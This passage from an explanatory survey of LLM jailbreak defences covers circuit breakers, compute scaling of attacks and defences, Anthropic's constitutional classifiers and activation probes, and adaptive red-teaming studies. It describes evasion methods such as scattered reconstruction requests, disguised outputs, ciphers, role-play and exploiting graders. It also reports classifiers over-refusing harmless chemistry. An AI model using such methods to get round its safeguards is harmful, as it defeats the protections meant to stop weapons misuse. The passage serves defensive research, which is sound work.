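They had suspected this from their experience with image classifiers, where an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. If such an attack has a low success rate, a poor search is a more likely explanation than a strong defence. The result isn't peculiar to circuit breakers, since the same attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model. Xhonneux and colleagues, whose team included Schwinn, had run an unlimited attack on their own adversarially trained models as a check, and it broke all of them.

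This result is fairly weak evidence about closed models, because their users can't set embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for that case. For an open-weight model the threat is real, and circuit breakers give little protection against a skilled attacker who has the weights. Such an attacker can also retrain the model. When Sheshadri and colleagues made models forget dangerous knowledge, repeated training on just two examples restored about 75% of the lost performance. Latent adversarial training reduced that to about 60%, which helps but would stop almost no one.

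The more damaging evidence for closed models came from hand-written jailbreaks. Schwinn and Geisler mention that outside testers were already using them to get past circuit breakers, in some cases just by changing how the harmful words were spaced. Zou and colleagues had also tested hand-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 6.8% of the time on Mistral and 0% on Llama 3, but those were fixed prompts written before the defence existed. They had also limited their claims to single-turn conversations, which leaves out jailbreaks that build up over several messages. Later tests covered many defences at once, with attackers adapting to them, and showed the same weakness more broadly.

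Circuit breakers are still useful, because they made common attacks much less effective with little loss of helpfulness. Attackers who could once copy a prompt now needed some skill or persistence. But the larger claim, that the method had escaped the usual cycle of attack and repair, turned out to be wrong.

### How attack and defence improve with computing power

If no training method stops every attacker, the long-run question is how much compute attackers and defenders each need to keep up with the other. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

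Most of their experiments used models that classify text, for example by deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. An attack succeeds if adding a short suffix to text the model had classified correctly makes it give the wrong answer. These attacks aren't jailbreaks, but success is easy to check and even tiny models can do the tasks, so the team could compare models of very different sizes. The team used the 2023 suffix search and two simpler attacks.

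Size alone didn't make models reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the suffix search succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, going from 124 million parameters to 6.7 billion made the attack more successful. Mazeika and colleagues had also found no link between size and resistance within families of chatbots. In the one experiment with harmful requests, larger Qwen models resisted better. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, since larger models learn more from each example.

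Attack success rates rose smoothly as attackers used more computing power, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models, and did not level off. A measured success rate therefore applies only to the amount of computing power used in the test. A defence that held an attack to a 2% success rate might do much worse against the same attack run with more computing power.

To compare the two sides, the team asked how much computing power an attack needs to reach a success rate of 2% after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the spending, the points lie roughly on a line. If its slope is s, the attacker's cost A grows with the defender's spending D as

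A ∝ D^s

With a slope of 1, the attack success rate would stay the same if both sides kept doubling their compute. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied. If it were 0.5, to take an illustrative number, the attacker would need only about 1.41 times as much compute each time the defender doubled its own. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, and the attacker would need 32 times as much. An attacker who had also doubled ten times would have 32 times as much as it needed.

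Two things make this less serious for defenders. First, the attacker needs more compute whenever the defender uses more, even if the increase is slow, so the training still shuts out anyone with a fixed budget, such as someone with a single graphics processor, even if attackers in general could keep pace. Second, the defender trains the model once and it may serve millions of people, while in these experiments the attacker had to spend compute on every input separately. A universal suffix would let the attacker reuse the same work across many inputs, but only until the provider blocked it.

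Increasing model size also helped the defender more than the attacker. Larger models needed more computing power for adversarial training because each example took more to process, but they learned more from each one and often generalised better to kinds of attack they hadn't trained on. Attacking them at a given success rate also took more computing power. If this pattern continues, attacking a sufficiently large and well-trained model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it depends on extending the trend well beyond the sizes they tested.

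The calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps using the same type of attack. Every attack in the study added a suffix, and more rounds of training make working suffixes harder to find. R2D2 made them much harder to find, but an attacker could avoid that difficulty entirely by switching to PAIR.

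## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

An attacker whose suffixes stop working can switch to role-play or a private code, but still wants the same information from the model. Someone seeking the production method for a nerve agent needs that method to appear in the answer, whatever the prompt. A developer can therefore train a safeguard classifier to recognise the subject instead of the jailbreak technique, as the bookshop's answer-checker does.

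Sharma and colleagues turned to classifiers after early experiments in which they fine-tuned a model on successful attacks. The improvement didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. With a separate filter, the developer can also change what it blocks without retraining the chatbot.

An attacker can disguise the answer as well as the question, and a content filter strict enough to catch disguised answers will also block harmless messages on related subjects. Anthropic has published two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025 and January 2026, and most of the work between them went into these two problems.

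### Written rules, synthetic examples and two filters

Sharma and colleagues call their written rules a "constitution". For chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals, and getting around export controls. The harmless list includes household cleaners, school laboratory work and the chemistry of soap. It also includes harmful activities such as making fake identity documents and running phishing scams, because these classifiers target only one kind of harm and the team left the rest to the chatbot's own refusal training.

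A model without refusal training then wrote requests on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and paraphrased the results and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless messages written by contractors and used no customer conversations. Including examples from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%. The team sets the blocking threshold to keep false refusals under a limit, so a classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions low scores can have a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

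The system uses two fine-tuned language models as classifiers, one to screen requests and one to screen answers. The input filter looks for forbidden subjects. It also blocks any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher or private code, whatever the code is for, because the output filter might be unable to read an answer written in it.

The output filter has to work while the chatbot is still writing, since users expect to see an answer appear word by word. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. In training, the estimate at token t is

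p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max_{s ≤ t} σ(z_s)

where z_t is the classifier's raw score at that token and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. The setting ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. With ω at 1, only the highest score so far counts, which matches real use, where one high score ends the answer for good. Training that way from the beginning can be unstable, because the model learns from just one token in each answer.

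A filter that stops an answer partway may already have let harmful text through. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, cutting off each blocked answer where the filter would have stopped it. Another language model judged the visible part harmful in 117 cases (1.17%).

### Testing the 2025 system

The team first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws. About 183 people actively took part, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single approach that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The team estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417), which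 may be too high because the estimate relies partly on the testers' own reports.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When the team required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best tester got answers to six across all their reports. Many of the better reports relied on softening the question until it seemed harmless, or on getting a very long answer that scored points through its length, so the testers were partly exploiting the automatic grader. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the team found a bug that sent up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

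But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. A filter this strict should be hard to get past, so its success is weak evidence about filters that a company could use in a product.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts on different versions of the system, which better shows what the classifiers added. A model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and using both filters lowered it to 0.5%. The starting figure was low, probably because testers had already watered down their questions to get past the filters.

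The team also tried to estimate what the best tester's results would mean in the real world. Suppose a project has 50 steps that must all succeed, and a person with an unguarded model completes each step with probability 0.95. The guarded model gives a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one 40% of the time, and with a half-detailed answer the person completes the step with probability 0.5. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of finishing the project falls from 0.95^50, about 7.7%, to 0.77^50, about 1 in 470,000. That is a roughly 36,000-fold reduction, and the team's own simulation gives about 100,000-fold.

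Sharma and colleagues call this an illustration, and the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the person can try each step twice and the attempts are independent, the two per-step success probabilities rise to 0.9975 and 0.947, and the reduction falls from a factor of 36,000 to about 13. The model is most convincing for people who can't tell that a step has failed or can't repeat it.

#### Synthetic attacks and the cost of the filter

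The updated version used a smaller model for the classifiers, had more rules for harmless content and covered only chemical weapons. The 95% refusal rate mentioned earlier comes from testing this version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes in its post on the system that it isn't statistically significant. The classifiers blocked harmless chemistry more often. In one set of harmless chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They also wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions from a test called GPQA, compared with 1.5% of the easier questions in MMLU. Larger classifiers generally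 made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones lacked the knowledge to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

#### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past at least one question, in more than 300,000 conversations and about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. A second came close. The successful approaches mostly used codes, role-play or harmless-sounding substitutes for sensitive words. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

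Participants in the challenge found a universal jailbreak in fewer hours than the earlier testers had spent without finding one. If Anthropic used the updated, more permissive classifiers, as the focus on chemical weapons suggests, that probably explains much of the difference. The conditions also favoured the attackers. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so it couldn't make the quick repairs that Peng and colleagues recommend.

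### Reading the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic's own testers found as they kept attacking the system. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent text and has the model put them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the request.

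For example, a customer of the bookshop could ask the chatbot to name every character after a flower and then ask how the story ends. An answer-checker that reads only the reply lets "the tulip did it" through, because the reply doesn't contain the character's real name.

These tricks make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive poor instructions. However, the large gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find another that reduces accuracy even less.

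The fix was a single exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the answer alongside it as the chatbot writes. In the bookshop example, the classifier could use the assigned flower names to interpret "tulip". Requests scattered in pieces also become easier to catch, because the model often reassembles them into something that looks like a code, which the classifiers had already learned to block. The team didn't need to train a new classifier, because their existing input filter worked well on the whole exchange.

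Testers then attacked both designs, this time with eight questions. The team counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the testers' own count. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. The old filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, but the team thinks the difference in models mattered little. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

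### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the computing that screening requires, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can flag exchanges on weak evidence, because a false alarm uses some extra computing but doesn't block the customer's request.

In their system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the large classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. To reduce it much further, the team had to replace the small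 classifier, which reads all traffic.

#### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small formula that takes the activations a model has already produced while reading and writing, and estimates from them whether the exchange is harmful. The basic version is

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

where ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, joined together from all the model's layers. Training sets the weights W and the number b. Wᵀψ_t means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. On Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

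Training is difficult mainly because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous afterwards. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, since half the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". The probe would then score harmless text too high.

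Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of M tokens,

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ_{k=0}^{M−1} (Wᵀψ_{t−k} + b)

so that a single odd token couldn't set off an alarm. With a window of four and scores of −3, −2, −3 and 6, the last token alone would give a probability above 99%, but the average is −0.5, which gives 38%. The best window was about 16 tokens. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

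They also weighted the loss towards the places where the probe was most suspicious:

L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label, and ℓ is the binary cross-entropy loss, which equals −log σ(z̄_t) for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − σ(z̄_t)) for a harmless one. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and the team set it to 1.

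Suppose a probe's averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −4 and 2, and the danger begins only at the third. The penalties are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.13. Their plain average, 2.72, would penalize the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. The weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so the weighted loss is only 0.15. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting adds a large penalty for one confident false alarm, which is appropriate because a single alarm can end an answer.

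The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose material was not in the training data. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small classifier in the cascade and nearly as few as the large one. Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's worked better than either alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

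Like Anthropic, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes and classifiers complement each other. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they used a probe and sent the conversations it was least certain about to a language model. The combination did better than either alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. They also found that their probe could miss an unethical request phrased in ethical-sounding language, such as one for "responsible money laundering".

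Anthropic argues in its announcement of the new system that probes are harder to fool because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That may be true for attackers who can't see those representations. But the 7,000 exchanges came from earlier tests, so nobody in them was trying to fool a probe. Skilled testers also got past circuit breakers, which, like probes, depend on a model's representations of harmful content.

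### The combined system and how much the tests show

In the final version, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15. With an example blocking threshold of zero, the classifier's score would narrowly outweigh the probe's, and the system would allow the exchange. If the classifier gave −3 instead, the combined score would be 0.30 and the system would block the exchange.

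The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The first column of figures gives the compute each system used relative to the old pair of filters, and the last gives the share of live traffic it blocked.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk findings / queries | Findings per thousand queries | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
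| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify from the company's own usage. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the compute needed to serve its model. But it refuses slightly more often than the two systems just above it in the table. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the old design as rebuilt for these tests, the drop is about 32%.

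The improvement in robustness is much less certain, because the counts are so small. If the old filters and the final system were equally easy to break, the 14 findings would fall between them in proportion to the number of queries, so each would have a 22% chance (198,000 out of 893,000) of landing on the final system. The chance that at most one of the 14 would do so is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

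A gap this large in favour of the final system would therefore occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps is slightly stronger. The three newer systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation against the old filters gives about 4.5%. This comparison pools three different designs after the fact, so it is suggestive at best.

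Anthropic also changed the tests for the cascade and the final system, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes probably made the testers more effective, in which case the improvement was larger than the table shows. But the effort behind each query varies, and testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, far fewer than the estimate for the 2025 prototype.

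A footnote in "Constitutional Classifiers++" is better evidence about determined attackers. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has since automated attacks on deployed classifiers. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system either, but the cascade's record shows that this doesn't rule one out.

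Anthropic built the classifiers, recruited and paid the testers, chose the questions and ran the automatic grader, so all the rates in the table come from the developer. The paper reports that the UK institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested versions of the system, but gives no separate results from their tests.

### Why the filters cover narrow, severe subjects

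At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a classifier blocks 5,000 of every ten million exchanges. The 2025 rate of 0.38% would block 38,000, and the prototype's 44% would block 4.4 million. These figures count every blocked exchange, so some of the 5,000 may be real attempts to get help with weapons. Suppose the ten million include 200 such attempts and the filter stops 190 of them. Then about 4% of the blocked exchanges are dangerous, and the other 4,810 come from people who did nothing wrong. Many of them would be chemists, biologists and students, judging by where the 2025 classifiers made their mistakes.

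A company may reasonably accept a filter that blocks a small share of traffic if it makes chemical or biological weapons harder to build. The trade-off changes as the company adds filters for more subjects. Twenty filters that each blocked a different 0.05% of traffic would together block 100,000 out of ten million exchanges.

Other subjects are also harder to separate from ordinary work. Very few people have an honest reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent in quantity, but people defending a computer network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it. An imperfect filter also achieves less when a single answer is enough to do the harm, because someone who wants one insulting paragraph, for example, can keep trying until an attempt gets through.

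Providers therefore concentrate their effort on a few subjects. Davies says this is why his team needed hours to break one model on biological misuse but only minutes on other subjects.

### Comparable filters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for biology in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and, if so, passes it to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe instead checks for signs of harm from the start. A topic filter is probably harder to fool with clever framing, but it also sends harmless biology conversations, such as those about students' homework, to the second classifier.

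In 2026, OpenAI extended its safeguards to hacking, where the line between honest and dangerous use is less clear. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a "High" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, and improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated testing had found. For GPT-6 Astra, which it rates at the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI has also put more work into the model's own refusals and into safeguards that consider several conversations together. It applies a stricter version of the model's rules to accounts it considers high-risk.

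OpenAI has published much less than Anthropic about how well its classifiers work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes the gain to the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its jailbreak evaluations target the main model without the product's safeguards. It adds that classifiers make harmful help much harder to get, but it gives no attack success rate for the complete system in that part of its tests.

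OpenAI is more open about how its safeguards may inconvenience users. It expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run, and it warns that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including work not directly related to cybersecurity. Advanced security work is initially open only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Restricting access by user is a sensible addition because attackers and defenders can ask the same question, and a person's purpose can't be determined from the text alone.

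Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that performed better than language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The lowest error rate came from a combined system that accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and passed the other 8% of cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's system instead passes every case that scores above a threshold to the classifier, which can overrule the probe even when the score is very high. Google's error bars are wide, so the combined system's advantage over a probe alone is uncertain. Like Anthropic's rates, these figures come from the company whose model the probes protect.

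## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Anthropic measured its probe on attacks that testers had written earlier. Developers often test defences this way, running known jailbreaks against a new defence and counting how many still work. A low count is weak evidence that future attacks will fail, because people wrote the old ones to beat other systems, and the developer could study them or train on them while building the defence. New attackers can look for whatever the finished defence misses.

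### Static, transferred and adaptive tests

Suppose the bookshop adds a filter that cuts off any reply containing a character's name. A tester tries 100 old jailbreaks, each of which previously made the chatbot name the culprit in a different novel. The filter stops all of them, so this static test gives an attack success rate of 0%.

The tester then runs a search program on a rival shop's chatbot, which has no filter. The program finds 100 prompts, and the tester tries them on the bookshop's chatbot. Four succeed, because the reply happens to be "the gardener did it", so this transferred test gives an attack success rate of 4%.

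Finally, the tester experiments on the bookshop's own chatbot, notices that replies stop at the first name, and asks for the culprit's occupation instead. This adaptive attack works for 90 of the 100 novels against the same filter.

Adaptive tests vary in strength. A program such as PAIR reads the target's replies and revises its prompts, but it uses the same general method on every target. In a stronger test, the attacker studies how the defence works and changes the method to suit it.

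### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original evaluations, attack success rates against most of the 12 were near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, assumed that the attacker knows how the system works, a long-standing rule in security. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

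| Type | Defences | How they work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add text that marks trusted passages, repeats the user's request or steers the model away from harmful answers |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Change the model's weights so that it resists attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text |
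| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about |

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, so their failure is less direct evidence about jailbreaks.

For each defence, the team picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used the 2023 suffix search only against RPO, because they consider gradient methods unreliable on language models. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model wrote an attack, saw the defended system's response and a score, and tried again. The team then trained it further on the attempts that scored well. In their search attack, another language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries. The team also ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, which attracted more than 500 people.

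The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues group Circuit Breakers with defences trained on a fixed set of attacks, but its training uses harmful answers, so a narrow list of training attacks can't explain its failure. Among the injection defences, StruQ failed in every case the team tested, and the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The attacker could redirect the model about as well with Data Sentinel as with no defence.

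The team tested the remaining defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads text that an attacker may have altered. In this table, "static" means one standard attack template from the benchmark, and "search" means the team's search attack. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini tasks completed |
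| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a static test would have given every defence on that model a perfect score. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model in three-quarters of cases. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

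Nasr and colleagues say the prompting defences made models no more robust. Their own results are slightly more favourable to the defences, since Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing useful work. They expect more attempts would close such gaps, which seems likely because the search varied a lot between runs and they ran it only once per case.

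People did better than the search program. Across 29 cases that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while in every case at least one participant succeeded. Some of that advantage came from having hundreds of people who could try each case. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

#### Advice on testing defences

Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on fixed lists of attacks. In their experience, defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They consider automated adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and warn against treating any particular attack program as the target to beat. Failing to break a defence doesn't prove that it works, so the tester should try as hard as possible to break it.

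"The Attacker Moves Second" recommends that companies use human testers and tell them which defences are in place. It also recommends that academics spend time trying to break their own defences and release them in a form that others can easily attack. Testers should check automatic graders, because an attack program can learn to exploit the grader instead of the defence. In the paper's test of StruQ, the attack program earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed little about the defence.

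#### What the study left out

The study didn't test a string block, a perplexity filter or the strongest deployed systems, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's biology safeguards. Apart from Model Armor, a proprietary Google product, the filters it tested were small classifiers that look for signs of an injected instruction. Anthropic's filters are larger and look for dangerous subject matter. The search attack also received each detector's confidence score, which a provider would normally hide.

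The 90% figures therefore don't predict how often an attacker would get past Anthropic's system. Anthropic's paid testers did attack the live system, so the company's red-teaming counts come from adaptive tests.

### Human testers over several turns

Circuit breakers did badly against human attackers in 2024. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B. The defences were circuit breakers; latent adversarial training; DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer; and Cygnet, a closed system from Gray Swan that also uses circuit breaking.

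The testers used an ordinary chat interface and could send as many messages as they liked. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second or third person sometimes tried again from scratch. A jailbreak counted only if both human reviewers and an automatic grader accepted it. The team also ran six automated attacks on the three open defences, but for Cygnet it quoted the developers' results.

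| Defence | Any of six automated attacks (%) | Human testers (%) | Average time of a successful attempt (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 70.4 | 16.5 |

The automated results don't even rank the defences correctly. Cygnet did best in its developers' automated tests, but people broke it more often than they broke circuit breakers.

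Li and colleagues caution against comparing the two columns directly. Human testing costs far more, and the human testers had several turns while every automated attack had one. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, so some of the gap may be due to conversation length rather than human skill, and a multi-turn automated attack might have narrowed it.

The testers also described problems that the success rates don't measure. Several said that circuit breakers turned a conversation into gibberish as soon as certain words came up, even in harmless medical questions. They got around this by using other words for the same things. One tester wouldn't have wanted to use any of the defended models.

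The team also tested a method that tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. In 240 hours of work on 43 questions, human attackers recovered answers about 26 percentage points more often than all six automated attacks combined. They still did worse than against the other defences, possibly because they were experts in jailbreaking, not biology, and couldn't always recognise a correct technical answer.

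### Defending against one subject only

Li and colleagues gave their testers 240 harmful requests on many subjects. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested whether it would be much easier to stop a model from helping with just one thing, making a bomb. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer went well beyond Wikipedia and gave enough detail for a schoolchild to build a lethal device. People judged the answers by hand.

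Testing a model only against known jailbreaks can make it look safer than it is. In one study, researchers tried a fixed list of 321 known jailbreaks. None worked on Claude 3, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and they worked 4–7% of the time on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then wrote one new request and adjusted its wording for each model. It succeeded in at least two of ten attempts on each of these models, and in all ten on GPT-4o. They also trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 attacks from HarmBench. None of the 321 known jailbreaks worked on these versions, but the new request still succeeded 10–60% of the time.

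Because most classifiers have an adjustable threshold, Wang and colleagues asked what share of ordinary requests each would have to refuse to catch every successful jailbreak. For example, if a successful jailbreak gets a harm score of 0.3 and 8% of ordinary requests score at least as high, stopping that jailbreak would mean refusing those requests too. The researchers called a classifier breached if that share was above 5%.

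Every classifier that Wang and colleagues tested failed against at least one attack. The best existing one, based on GPT-4o, would have needed to refuse no more than 0.24% of ordinary requests to stop PAIR and the new hand-written request. But when the researchers got the chatbot to format its answer in a way that misled the classifier, stopping the attack would have meant refusing every ordinary request. They think the classifier's greater ability created this weakness.

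They then built their own classifier, which reads the request and the answer together and works through a checklist. They refined it against automated attacks and more than 3,000 attempts by visitors to a website, six of which produced viable jailbreaks. The final version withstood all their adaptive attacks, but one of the 321 old jailbreaks beat it consistently. The classifier gave only a yes or no, so they could not make it stricter by adjusting a threshold. A fixed list is therefore still a useful minimum test, since it can reveal weaknesses that adaptive testers have missed, although passing it proves little.

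This study used a strict standard. It counted Claude 3 Opus as broken by PAIR when only 0.03% of attempts succeeded. It also gave attackers the classifier's instructions and, where possible, its probabilities, which is more than most real attackers have. But a company that wants to stop a single dangerous answer may need a standard this strict, and the hand-written request would have counted as a successful attack even under a much looser one.

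### Claude models in 2026

The models and classifiers in those tests are now old. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran similar comparisons on three recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to child safety. Some attacks used fixed disguises, such as ciphers, split-up text and standard role-play templates. In another attack, called PAP, a language model reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing the target's reply. In TAP, a language model tried several versions, read the replies and developed the most promising ones. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the answer as harmful.

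| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| PAP, one persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
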